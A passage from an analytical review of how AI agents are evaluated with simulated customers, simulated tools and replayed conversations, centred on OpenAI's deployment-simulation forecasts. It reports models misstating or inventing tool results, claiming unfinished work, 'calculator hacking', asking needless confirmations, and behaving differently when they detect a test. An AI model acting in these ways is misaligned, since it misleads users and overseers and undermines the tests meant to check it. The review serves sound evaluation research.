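Both studies found that simulated customers are too polite and that the choice of model affects the agent's apparent success. They seem to disagree about message length, since Seshadri and colleagues found that people and simulated customers averaged similar numbers of words per message. But people mix very short messages with long ones, which an average can obscure. The studies also report different calibration errors for GPT-4o as the customer, 15.1 points in the first and 9.6 in the second. Zhou and colleagues set each task's difficulty by averaging over all the simulated customers, so chance results from one model in a few runs had little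 effect on how tasks were sorted. This may explain part of the difference in error, though the agent and most of the tasks also differed.

### Matching behaviour or matching outcomes

A simulated customer can produce nearly the right success rates while behaving quite unlike a person, as these results from Zhou and colleagues show.

| Customer | Outcome error (ECE) | User-Sim Index |
|---|---|---|
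| People, compared with other people | 0.081 | 92.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.081 | 60.3 |
| GPT-4o | 0.096 | 71.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.119 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.172 | 73.5 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet has the same outcome error as a second group of people, but its index is among the lowest of the general-purpose models. GPT-5.1 behaves more like a person but predicts the agent's success much less accurately.

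Some of the behaviour in the index probably doesn't affect the agent. Simulated customers use far more dashes than people do, but this is unlikely to make an agent cancel the wrong order. The customer's behaviour may also have little effect on the result of some tasks. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) describes an audit in which agents that did nothing passed 38 per cent of a set of airline booking tasks. If the correct outcome is to leave the database unchanged, very different customers can lead to the same result.

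The outcome error also averages the tasks within each of five levels, so a simulated customer that makes one task too easy and another too hard can still score well. With an average of 33 tasks per level, two groups of people with identical tendencies would differ by about 0.08 by chance alone, so the study can't distinguish a very accurate simulated customer from a perfect one.

The most worrying explanation is that the simulation's errors offset each other. Suppose the airline's current agent fails in 10 per cent of conversations because customers leave out their booking number, and another 10 per cent succeed only because customers correct the agent's mistakes. A simulated customer who always gives the number and never corrects a mistake would produce the same success rate as real customers. If a new agent asked for the missing number, its success rate would be 10 points higher with real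 customers but unchanged in the simulation.

The airline could change one behaviour of the simulated customer at a time and see which changes affect the agent's success. It could then fit those behaviours to the logs. This would be better than fitting the simulated customer to the success rate alone, or trying to match every feature of how its customers write. The airline could then use the success rate to check the calibration. If the simulated rate still differs from the real one, the simulated customer is probably missing a behaviour that matters.

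Matching even a few behaviours to those of real people is difficult when the simulated user is adjusted through written instructions. Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks with a prompt that asked for gradual disclosure, varied tone, uncertainty and frustration after errors. The share of polite messages fell from 44 to 28 per cent, closer to the 11 per cent among people. But the share expressing uncertainty, which had been about right at 7 per cent, rose to 13 per cent, and the outcome error rose from 0.18 to 0.29. An instruction about one behaviour can evidently change others, unlike a numerical setting such as the time-out rate, which can be adjusted by itself.

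### Role-players are not customers

The participants in both studies were pursuing assigned goals, which they could misread or forget, and had no real order at stake. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. They blamed the customer alone for 62.2 per cent of the failures with people and 40.0 per cent of those with simulated customers. Real customers also make some of the errors that participants made, such as misunderstanding a question, but other errors may occur only because participants had instructions to follow. For example, a participant who changes her mind about exchanging a keyboard fails the task, though a real customer who did the same wouldn't be making an error.

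In a survey by Zhou and colleagues, participants considered the task successful in 70.6 per cent of the conversations that the scoring program had failed, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33 per cent of those it had passed. The success rate of 63.6 per cent therefore measures agreement with an answer key more than customer satisfaction. Agents do better with simulated customers, perhaps partly because the models playing those customers follow instructions more carefully than real people do.

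Quality control can introduce an error in the other direction. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5 to judge how well each participant had played the role and kept only the conversations that passed. GPT-5 rejected six of 40 conversations that one of the researchers considered acceptable. A filter like this removes people who weren't trying, but it may also remove some of the carelessness an airline would see in its real customers.

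The airline's own logs record people with real bookings and real deadlines, but they contain no hidden instruction against which a program could score the result. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) used similar data from 351 sessions in which people built things such as web apps and games with agents. A language model extracted each person's goal, constraints and manner from the session, and a simulated user then pursued the same goal with another agent.

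Zhou, Hsu and colleagues had no answer key for telling good simulated users from bad ones, so they introduced ten faults, such as pursuing the wrong goal, stopping too early or approving broken work, and checked whether existing measures gave the faulty users lower scores. Three earlier sets of measures detected five or six of the ten. Their combined scores even favoured groups of simulated users told to accept broken work. The researchers' new measures detected all ten, but they were developed with the same faults in mind, so a fairer test would use faults chosen by somebody else. None of the six simulated users compared was best at all three tasks: ranking agents, matching the general behaviour of users and reproducing individual users.

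### Attempts to build better simulated users

A common remedy is to train or steer the simulated user with real conversations. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes UserLM, a model trained on the human side of conversations with assistants, and reports that assistants appear to perform worse with it. This could reflect weaknesses in the assistants that don't show up with cooperative users, or faults in UserLM itself. Zhou and colleagues found that UserLM sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent, and they attribute the low success rates with such specialised user models mainly to the models' poor instruction-following. Lower success rates are an improvement only if they are closer to the rates with real people.

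*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) describes a method that searches for better instructions for the simulated user without changing the model. A program writes several personas for each task, such as a distracted commuter or a customer who answers only one question at a time. A language model repeatedly revises the program so that the conversations resemble human ones on 19 features and cover the same range of behaviour. In a blind test, 16 annotators judged simulated customers with these personas to be human 80.4 per cent of the time, compared with 80.0 per cent for real participants and 46.5 per cent for the default simulated customer.

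How human a simulated user seems is a poor guide to how well it predicts outcomes. *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) compared several methods on 483 of the human conversations that Zhou and colleagues had collected, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The table shows how far each method's success rate was from the 61 per cent with real people, for two models playing the customer.

| Added persona | GPT-5.4 Mini as customer | Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite as customer |
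|---|---|---|
| None | 9 points | 21 points |
| Personas from *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* | 22 points | 34 points |
| CUE | 9–10 points | 12 points |

The personas that annotators found so convincing made the forecast worse with both models. CUE, Kantharuban and Mueller's own method, compresses a recorded conversation into a list of numbers representing the user's style and behaviour, then turns the numbers into written instructions. They trained it on about 170,000 other conversations, without labels showing which ones had succeeded. CUE improved the forecast a great deal with Gemini and made no difference with GPT-5.4 Mini. With Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model, it increased the gap from 21 points to more than 30.

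In coding, too, simulated users can pass for real ones. *SWE-Together* (2026) reports that four annotators, shown pairs of sessions, mistook the simulated user for the real one 46 per cent of the time, which is not reliably different from guessing. Yet that study's measures were among those that missed several of the faults Zhou, Hsu and colleagues planted. Annotators can judge whether a message sounds human but would find it much harder to notice that simulated users as a group give up too rarely.

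Personas that forecast badly may still be useful for training, because an agent can benefit from practising with customers who are more difficult, or more often difficult, than real ones. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* trained one agent on conversations with the default simulated customer and another on a mixture that included the paper's personas. In 239 conversations with 36 people, the agent trained on the mixture succeeded 36.4 per cent of the time and the other agent 29.5 per cent. If the conversations were split evenly between the agents, the margin of error on this difference is about 12 points, so the result is encouraging but far from certain.

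### Newer agents

Both human studies used agents that are no longer current, but *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the choice of simulated customer matters no less with better agents. In its tests, an agent built on GPT-5.5 succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with people, and between 82.4 and 84.4 per cent of the time when leading general-purpose models played the customer. With models trained specifically to simulate users, the success rate came within 10.3 points of the human figure. One of these models was the paper's own, trained partly on people's explanations of why they had written each message.

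However, 63.6 per cent is exactly the rate that Zhou and colleagues measured with GPT-5.2. If Phan and colleagues took their human figure from that study, the gap of about 20 points reflects both easier customers and a better agent. Such a comparison can be misleading. Zhou and colleagues replaced GPT-5.2 with Gemini 3.1 Pro in some of the simulated conversations but kept the human results from GPT-5.2. The outcome error of GPT-3.5-turbo as the customer then fell from 0.339 to 0.105, although the model imitated people no better than before. A replication with a newer agent therefore needs new conversations between that agent and people.

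Comparisons may need less precise calibration than forecasts do. *HAS-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents do better when a person can take part in the task than when they work alone. On 60 tasks, replacing the model that simulated the person changed the size of the benefit but never its direction. This is reassuring for large, consistent effects, but less so for an airline choosing between two agents whose success rates differ by 3 points, since the choice of simulated customer alone can change a success rate by 9 points.

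## Reproducing tools and the systems behind them

In one respect, an agent's tools are harder to imitate than its customers, because the tools' replies depend on facts that appear nowhere in the conversation. For example, when a passenger asks to move to the evening flight, the agent calls a tool to look for seats. The reply depends on how many seats other people have already bought, whether the airline has switched to a smaller aircraft, and whether the reservation system is responding. If the agent then books a seat, every later reply has to take that booking into account.

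A flight change might need ten tool calls, but Williams, Sheahan and colleagues note in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study from June 2026, that a typical agent's run can involve hundreds of calls that read or change something outside the conversation. Small errors add up over a run that long. If a simulation gets 99 per cent of replies right and its errors are independent, the chance of getting all 200 replies right in one run is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, the chance is 82 per cent. Many wrong replies do no harm, but one early in the run can lead the agent to take actions it would never have taken with the real system.

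Tool failures also matter. *Faithful Simulation of User–Agent–Environment Interactions for Scalable LLM Agent Evaluation* reports that the reliability of the environment was the dominant factor in agents' success across thousands of simulated scenarios. The way an agent calls tools can change the result too. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026), Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61 per cent of runs when a program extracted the calls from its text, and in 93.5 per cent when it used its built-in call format. This supports Reid and colleagues' advice to test an agent in the configuration it will be deployed in.

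### Why the live system is not a safe substitute

Connecting the agent to the real reservation system would give the right replies. Williams and colleagues object that this defeats the purpose of testing before release, because the harms the test should forecast, such as leaks of sensitive information or damaging changes, could happen during the test. In a test of 1,000 conversations, an agent that wrongly cancels a booking in 2 per cent of them would cancel about 20 real bookings. Telling the agent that everything is fictional doesn't help if the connection is real. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, that misconfigured evaluations had let its models reach three organisations' real systems.

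The tester also cannot rerun a live conversation from the same starting point once the agent has booked the last seat. Some tools change their answers even if the agent does nothing. *Firefly* (2026), a method for producing training data from real tools, gives weather and stock prices as examples.

Read-only access prevents the agent from changing records, but it also prevents the agent from finishing any task that requires a change. The agent may still leak information, since a search sent to an outside service can contain a customer's details.

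### Working copies

A working copy runs as ordinary code on its own data, like the tools in τ-bench, but imitates a particular real system. A company that runs its own booking software can install a second copy for testing. If the software belongs to someone else, the tester has to imitate it from outside.

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Persona*, reproduced tools for services such as Instagram and Lark, a workplace app. They opened test accounts, wrote valid calls to each tool and recorded the replies. A language model then altered the calls so that they should fail, for example by leaving out a required field, giving a number outside the allowed range or combining contradictory values. The researchers sent these calls to the real services too, because documentation often omits a tool's limits and how it reports errors. A language model then used the recordings to write a Python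 program for each tool. The programs share a set of records, so an event that the agent adds to a calendar is still there at the next call.

The tester has to match both the rules and the records to the deployment. Probing the real service reveals its rules, but only for the kinds of call the tester tries. Wang and colleagues filled their records with real public posts where they could and invented content elsewhere, which is enough for comparing agents. But a copy of the airline's system with the right rules and half-empty flights would seldom show what the agent does when the evening flight is full. To test that, the airline would need a snapshot of its own bookings, with the private details replaced.

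Working copies also tend to run more smoothly than the real systems. A copy on a quiet test machine doesn't slow down at busy times, and nobody else buys the last seat between the agent's search and its booking. The tester has to add such events at rates taken from the airline's records. A copy of another company's service also becomes outdated when that company changes the original.

### Replies invented by a language model

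Williams and colleagues trace the idea of a tool simulator to ToolEmu, which Ruan, Dong and colleagues presented in 2024 as a way to find risks in agents without building the tools. A language model reads a description of the tool and the agent's call, then writes what the tool might have returned. This works for finding possible failures, because a plausible output is enough to show that an agent would delete the wrong file, for example. But forecasting how often the agent will do so requires outputs that match those of a particular system.

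The tester can adjust mostly text here: the tool's description, examples of its replies, and notes on the current state of the records. *SynthTools* (2025) describes a simulator that works from such notes. Its developers revised the prompts by hand whenever they found a bad reply, and then had another language model check thousands of replies. Because the tools were invented, these checks could show that the replies were consistent, but not that they matched a real service.

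*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) made a stricter comparison. It took 400 tool calls from 167 artificial systems, such as one for managing investment funds and another for phone log-ins, and ran the program code to get the true result of each call. Seven language models were shown the call, the tool's code and the records as they stood before the call, and had to predict the tool's reply and every change to the records. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the program's result exactly.

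When a call changed nothing, the models correctly left the records unchanged 99 to 100 per cent of the time. On the 300 calls that changed something, the best model predicted the new records correctly 23 per cent of the time and the worst 10 per cent. Letting the models reason before answering raised the best result only to about 25 per cent. Liu and colleagues also tested a larger set with 100 calls for each number of changes. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the seven models.

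| Changes made by the call | Records correct | Reply correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98–100% | 57–69% |
| 1 | 53–81% | 27–95% |
| 2 | 22–39% | 33–93% |
| 5 | 1–6% | 27–87% |
| 7 | 6–24% | 11–89% |
| 12 | 0–10% | 23–56% |

The partial recovery at seven changes suggests that something besides the number of changes matters. In the original set, the models often succeeded when one call made many identical changes, such as blocking ten consecutive days in a property's calendar, but did badly when the changes differed. For example, checking a one-time passcode altered five fields in three places, and none of the seven models got all five right.

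One of those five fields was the time of the check, which no model could know. Qwen3.5 was wrong only because its time was 34 seconds off, an error that would hardly affect a test of an agent. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) uses a more lenient scoring guide that allows reasonable differences in real-time numbers. But unpredictable values explain only part of the poor results. For the six models whose failures Liu and colleagues analysed, values generated at run time appeared in 23 to 28 per cent of the failures on calls with three or more changes. Excusing all of those failures would still leave the models wrong on roughly 58 to 70 per cent of such calls.

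In another respect, the test was easier than real use because each prediction started from the correct records. In a long run, a tool simulator often has to infer the current state from earlier calls, and its mistakes carry over into later responses.

The most troublesome errors are those the agent can't see. For four of the seven models, 50 to 64 per cent of the wrong predictions on calls with three or more changes came with a correct reply. In the airline's simulation, the agent might read that it has moved the booking when the simulator has failed to release the old seat. If the tester scores the agent by the final state of the database, as τ-bench does, the simulator's mistake counts against the agent.

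Other errors match how such systems usually work, but not how the simulated system works. In one case, three wildlife sightings should have been accepted. DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected them as duplicates made within a minute of each other, though they were more than 11 days apart, and three other models rejected valid latitudes. A simulated reservation system could similarly refuse a flight change because of a rule that many airlines have but this one doesn't. The refusal would look realistic in a transcript, so a tester could detect the error only by checking the airline's rules.

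Specialised training helped a little. A small model that Liu and colleagues trained on other systems of the same kind got the records right in 45.3 per cent of all 400 cases, compared with 42.3 per cent for the best large model. On calls with five or six changes, it did no better than the large models.

These errors need not ruin every test. *Gecko* (2026) describes a test in which a language model judged whether agents had completed their tasks. The model correctly classified 96.7 per cent of the successes when the agents used real tools and 91.3 per cent when they used simulated ones, and 87.5 per cent of the failures in both cases. On those tasks, simulating the tools led the judge to mark more successful runs as failures, but not to miss more failures. That error is less dangerous in a safety test, though an airline with different tools might see the opposite.

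### Combining recorded and invented replies

Testers can reduce how much a simulator invents by using recorded replies where they exist. The simulator in *Firefly* stores calls to real tools and the replies they received. If the agent repeats a stored call, it gets the stored reply. If not, a language model checks whether any of the most similar stored calls means the same thing, as when two searches differ only in a plural. If none does, the simulator returns an error. Of all the replies that reached the agent, 78.9 per cent were byte-for-byte identical to real ones.

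The airline could fill such a store from its logs, but this would bias the test towards the agent that produced them. Suppose the old agent always looked up reservations by booking number and a new one sometimes uses the surname and flight date. The real system accepts both, but the store has no replies to the second kind of search, so the new agent receives an error and appears worse than it is. An error is arguably better than an invented booking, and it may do little harm when the goal is to generate training data. But a tester comparing two agents should at least count the artificial errors each one receives.

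A recorded reply can also contradict what the agent has just done. After the agent cancels a booking, the store may still return a reply that shows the booking as active. The simulation therefore has to track changes made during the run, and the results from EnvSimBench suggest using a program with a database for this. The language model can then supply only the replies that neither the code nor a recording can provide.

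### OpenAI's tool simulator and its four aids

Williams and colleagues built a more elaborate mixture for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, using about 120,000 runs in which OpenAI employees had used it. They kept the first part of each recorded run, called the prefix, and had a newer model, GPT-5.5, continue from there. GPT-5.4 simulated the tools, with four aids.

The simulator could read the original run. If GPT-5.5 made the same tool call as the earlier model, the simulator could return the same reply, and if the call was similar, it could adapt the old reply. This also reproduced temporary faults such as a lost connection, which Williams and colleagues consider important because unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour. The original run becomes less useful as the new model's actions diverge from the earlier model's.

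The simulator also had a copy of the project's code as it stood at the time of the run. It could run commands there and return the actual results, as long as they didn't need the network or anything else outside the copy. For other calls, it could search a database of calls and replies from other conversations to see how a given tool usually replied. It also had read-only access to network services, so it could look up what a call would probably have returned.

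The airline could assemble similar aids from the old agent's conversations, a dated snapshot of its bookings, its logs, and a live flight-status service that the simulator can read but not change. These sources can conflict because the live service shows today's flights, the snapshot shows last March's, and neither includes the cancellation the new agent made a minute ago. A language model has to reconcile them and may make mistakes.

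Nearly all the added realism in this design comes from records of one deployment. The design adds few settings that the tester must estimate, which avoids much of the difficulty described earlier, but another company would have to collect its own records. The method also depends on having such records. Williams and colleagues sampled runs for which they had the full state of the code, so their results may not extend to work that depends on systems nobody has saved.

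### What the judge test shows

To test how realistic the simulated runs were, Williams and colleagues gave a judge based on GPT-5.4 pairs of continuations from the same prefix, one real and one simulated, in random order, and asked it to pick the real one. Without the aids, the judge picked the simulated run in 11.6 per cent of pairs. With all four, it did so in 49.5 per cent, about what guessing would give. Each aid seemed to help by itself, and the benefits accumulated.

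This is strong evidence that the aids make the runs look more real, but the 49.5 per cent figure needs careful interpretation. Williams and colleagues had used agents to revise the prompts over eight rounds, alternating between improving the simulator's ability to fool the judge and the judge's ability to detect simulated runs. Fooling a revised judge is more impressive than fooling an unrevised one, but the simulator had also been repeatedly adapted to this particular judge. Both used GPT-5.4, so the judge may have failed to flag the simulator's mistakes as unrealistic. A better test would fix the simulator's prompt, then have a judge based on another model, or engineers who know the codebase, assess runs that were not used in the tuning.

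Even a perfect judge's results could fail to show that a simulator omits the events that matter most for a forecast. Suppose that 1 per cent of real runs contain a certain kind of tool failure that the simulator never produces, and that the simulated runs are otherwise flawless. The judge can identify the real run in that 1 per cent of pairs and has to guess in the rest. It will therefore pick the simulated run as the real one in 0.99 × 50 = 49.5 per cent of pairs, the same rate that Williams and colleagues observed. For the airline, whose agent fails in 2 per cent of conversations because of time-outs, such a simulator could leave out half of the failures or more.

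In addition, GPT-5.4 produced the real continuations and GPT-5.5 the simulated ones, so a judge that does no better than chance has also failed to tell the two models apart. Before replacing one model with the other, a tester wants to know whether they differ in how often they misbehave, and the judge's score doesn't show this. Similarly, people took the personas from *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* for real customers, yet the personas made the forecast of the agent's success worse.

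Williams and colleagues report that when GPT-5.4 itself continued the runs in simulation, it misbehaved at rates similar to those in the real internal data. This supports the simulator more directly than the judge test does, but it is also the easiest case. GPT-5.4 is likely to repeat many of its original calls, and the original run already contains the replies to those.

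## Replaying recorded conversations to forecast a new model's behaviour

The tool simulator for Codex is part of a larger method that Williams and colleagues call Deployment Simulation. They take recorded conversations between real users and an older model, have a new model write the next reply, and count how often it misbehaves. They treated these counts as forecasts and later compared them with how the same models behaved after release. Most of their study uses ordinary ChatGPT conversations rather than coding work.

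### The five steps

Suppose the airline already has an agent in service and wants to know how a newer one would behave. The tester first picks customers' messages at random from recent logs and keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message. If the chosen message is the customer's third, this prefix contains the customer's three messages and the old agent's first two replies.

Second, the new agent answers the last message under conditions as close as possible to the live service's. The conversation ends with that reply.

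The third step is an audit, an automated search of the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. For example, the new agent might promise customers a confirmation email it has no way to send.

Fourth, the tester adds any such discovery to the list of known problems and writes a fixed grading instruction for each problem. A language model uses these instructions to grade the replies. If the grader flags 30 of 100,000 replies, the forecast for the live service is 30 per 100,000. The tester then freezes the forecasts and instructions so that nobody can adjust them to suit the outcome.

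The fifth step, the calibration check, comes after release, when the same graders go through real conversations with the new agent. The tester compares the results with the forecast to see whether the list of problems was complete, whether each problem became more or less common as predicted, and how close the predicted rates were to the real ones.

Williams and colleagues write X → Y when model X replies to conversation prefixes from model Y's traffic. For example, 5.4 → 5.2 means GPT-5.4 continues conversations that people started with GPT-5.2.

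### Real messages in their real proportions

Replay needs no simulated customer, because real people wrote every customer message in the prefix, complete with impatience, spelling mistakes and missing booking numbers. Replay also needs no invented task mix. If four in five messages in the logs are about baggage, about four in five randomly drawn prefixes will be too. Each combination of features turns up about as often as it did in the logs, so the tester who struggled to estimate 64 rates from 400 conversations doesn't have to estimate any of them.

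But the forecasts apply only to the kind of traffic in the logs. Williams and colleagues used ChatGPT conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and all traffic from OpenAI's API, so an airline's service agent built on the API would be outside their sample.

The forecasts are rates per reply, not per conversation. If each conversation had ten replies and a problem occurred independently in 35 of every 100,000 replies, it would affect about 350 of every 100,000 conversations.

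### What the forecasts got right

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 with GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern unsafe content, such as harassment or encouraging delusions, and nine concern the model's own conduct, such as claiming to have finished work it hasn't done. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect, but finalized those for GPT-5.4 before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes.

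The researchers compared the method with two simpler ones. One assumes that the new model misbehaves exactly as often as the last. The other uses Challenging Prompts, a collection of past conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. OpenAI runs this collection on each new model, but it covers only nine of the 20 categories.

Across the three changes of model, 13 of the rates that both methods could forecast rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction correctly for 12 of these (92 per cent) and Challenging Prompts for seven (54 per cent). When Williams and colleagues included the categories that Challenging Prompts doesn't cover, replay was right for 84 per cent of changes of at least that size.

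The gap between 92 and 54 per cent overstates the difference somewhat. Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts concern extremist content, where neither the old nor the new model failed on any prompt, so the method predicted no direction of change. Without those three cases, replay gets nine out of ten right and Challenging Prompts seven. Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, and replay got all four right.

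Before release, a tester also knows only which rates the simulation forecasts will change a lot, not which ones actually will. In the published figures for the same nine categories, replay produced 12 forecasts of a change of at least 1.5-fold, and ten of them had the right direction. The two wrong forecasts were both for GPT-5.2. Replay forecast large falls in violent content and in help with violent wrongdoing, but the first hardly changed and the second rose.

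The direction of a change is easier to forecast than an exact rate because it comes from comparing two simulations, and a bias that affects both equally cancels out. For unsafe answers about self-harm, the simulated rate fell from 6.2 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2 to 5.5 with GPT-5.4, and the real rate fell from 5.0 to 3.7. Comparing the simulated rate of 5.5 with GPT-5.2's real rate of 5.0 would have wrongly suggested a rise.

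The forecast rates were often close to the observed ones. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI's summary of the study, gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, with the largest errors roughly ten times that. The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
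| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row is the method's best result. False statements about tools tripled, and replay forecast the new rate to within 5 per cent.

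Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates, on a logarithmic scale, over all 60 combinations of category and model. Even a crude forecast can correlate well, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others with every model. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the replay forecasts and 0.87 for forecasts that reuse GPT-5.2's real rates.

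### Where the forecasts failed

The comparison with "nothing changes" was the study's main statistical test, and replay did not pass it. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast rate p with

L(p) = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

where N is the number of real replies and K the number that showed the behaviour. A lower score is better. They averaged the difference between the two methods' scores over the 20 categories, then calculated how often the average would favour replay at least as much if one swapped the two methods' scores at random within each category. The answer was 66 per cent of the time (p = 0.66), so the test gives no support for the claim that replay forecasts better than assuming no change.

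Replay had the better score in 11 of the 20 categories but a slightly worse average. The average depends mostly on common behaviours, because being wrong by a factor of two about something that happens 200 times in 100,000 worsens it about a hundred times as much as the same mistake about something that happens twice. Invented facts hurt replay the most in this comparison, and false statements about tools helped it almost as much. Without invented facts, replay would have had the better average. OpenAI expressed doubts in two later documents about how reliably it measures invented facts, but dropping the category after seeing the result would defeat the purpose of fixing the test in advance.

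Replay had a smaller error than the "nothing changes" forecast in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine. This pattern is partly due to how the categories were split. The error of the "nothing changes" forecast is the size of the change, so that forecast necessarily does worse in the categories with large changes.

The second test compared replay with rates estimated from Challenging Prompts, and its result shifted as Williams and colleagues revised the inputs.

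| Version of the GPT-5.4 forecasts | p against "nothing changes" | p against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March 2026, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, after release, outcomes unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected after seeing outcomes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

In April they had improved the simulation and registered new forecasts. After seeing the outcomes, they found two mistakes in the figures for the simpler methods, and correcting both made replay look worse. They deserve credit for the corrections, but they had not fixed the final analysis in advance, and they say the second result is not confirmatory. Replay was also compared with a weak baseline. To convert Challenging Prompts scores into rates, they fitted a line for each category through data from only three earlier models. For help with non-violent wrongdoing, the line predicted a rate of 0.7 per 100,000, but the actual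 rate was 11.4.

The forecasts made before GPT-5.4's release therefore passed neither test. OpenAI's summary and The Decoder's news article, *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, both report that replay did well on the larger changes but omit that it failed to beat a forecast of "nothing changes" overall.

Replay's worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast rate was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The forecast implied a steep fall from GPT-5.2's rate, but the rate tripled.

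Calculator hacking is also the main evidence that the audit works. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that auditing a simulated GPT-5.1 deployment would have revealed it before release. They ran that audit after the release, on one fairly common behaviour they already knew about, and they call the evidence limited. Noticing a behaviour takes only a few examples, but forecasting its rate requires the simulation to produce it as often as the real service does.

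### Separating the two sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because people use the new model differently from the old one, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions of the real service. Williams and colleagues separated the two after release by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own real traffic. With r for a simulated rate, the whole error is a product:

forecast / real rate = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / real rate]

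The first ratio measures the traffic error, because the model and the simulation stay the same and only the source of the prefixes changes. The second ratio uses GPT-5.4's own traffic on both sides, so any difference comes from the simulated environment.

Suppose the airline's new agent mishandles 4 per cent of real messages. It mishandles 2 per cent when replayed on its own conversations and 1 per cent when replayed on the old agent's. Replaying has halved the forecast, and using the old agent's conversations has halved it again. If the old agent's conversations had given 4 per cent, the two errors, each a factor of two, would have cancelled and the forecast would have been exactly right. A good forecast for one model therefore doesn't show that the simulation is sound, just as a simulated customer can match a success rate through offsetting errors.

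The environment caused the largest errors for GPT-5.4. With a perfect environment, the worst error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the error for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was software that sampled replies differently from the software that serves ChatGPT's users. They have since corrected this.

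The environment error is a model discrepancy, as defined earlier. Replaying a model on its own traffic is the extra measurement that separates this error from the effect of changing traffic, but it doesn't show which part of the environment causes the error. Measuring the error for the new model also requires real conversations with that model, so before release the tester can measure it only for the old model and hope that it is similar for the new one.

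The traffic error was smaller but not negligible. The GPT-5.2 prefixes came from 11 December to 31 January, and the GPT-5.4 outcomes came from 12 to 26 March, almost six weeks later. In a typical category, the rate varied more within one model's deployment than between one model and the next, although OpenAI's changes to the models' standing instructions may explain some of that variation. Williams and colleagues sampled over long periods to cover more kinds of use, but now think the most recent conversations might have been better.

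### Whether the model can tell that it is being tested

Evaluation awareness threatens ecological validity. Suppose the airline's agent notices that every test customer is called Jane Doe and becomes more careful about refunds. Its failure rate in the test then reflects how it behaves when it believes it is being checked, which may differ from how it behaves with real customers. A safety factor wouldn't reliably correct the forecast, because the tester doesn't know how much better the agent behaved in the test.

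Williams and colleagues compared transcripts from real conversations with GPT-5.2, from replays of GPT-5.2 on its own traffic, and from conventional tests of coding, mathematics and misconduct. They asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 whether each transcript came from real use or a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was undergoing an alignment test, and for any discussion of how it would be graded or monitored.

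| Sign of evaluation awareness | Real use | Replay | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classed as a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests) |
| Reasoning about grading or monitoring | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The copy that sorted the transcripts relied largely on format, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. In most of the real conversations it mistook for tests, people were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. Replay keeps such cues at their natural frequency because it keeps the users' own messages.

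This is good evidence that replayed chats don't look like tests to GPT-5.2, although the case was favourable because the model was continuing its own conversations. Equal averages also don't rule out a difference in the conversations that matter most. If the few replays that do look like tests are also the ones with harmful requests, test awareness could still distort the forecast for serious misbehaviour.

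The advantage shrinks when part of the environment must be simulated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a later model, describes replays of employees' work with Codex in which a simulator generated the tools' responses. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6 per cent of the simulated runs, compared with 2.8 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76 per cent in the original traffic. Part of the difference may come from Astra itself, because the original runs came from several models. Reasoning about grading and monitoring was also about equally common in real and simulated runs. OpenAI therefore gives more weight to its judge test, in which the judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 42.6 per cent of the time. But the judge was GPT-5.6 Sol, and its failure to notice a simulation is only weak evidence that Astra would miss it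 too.

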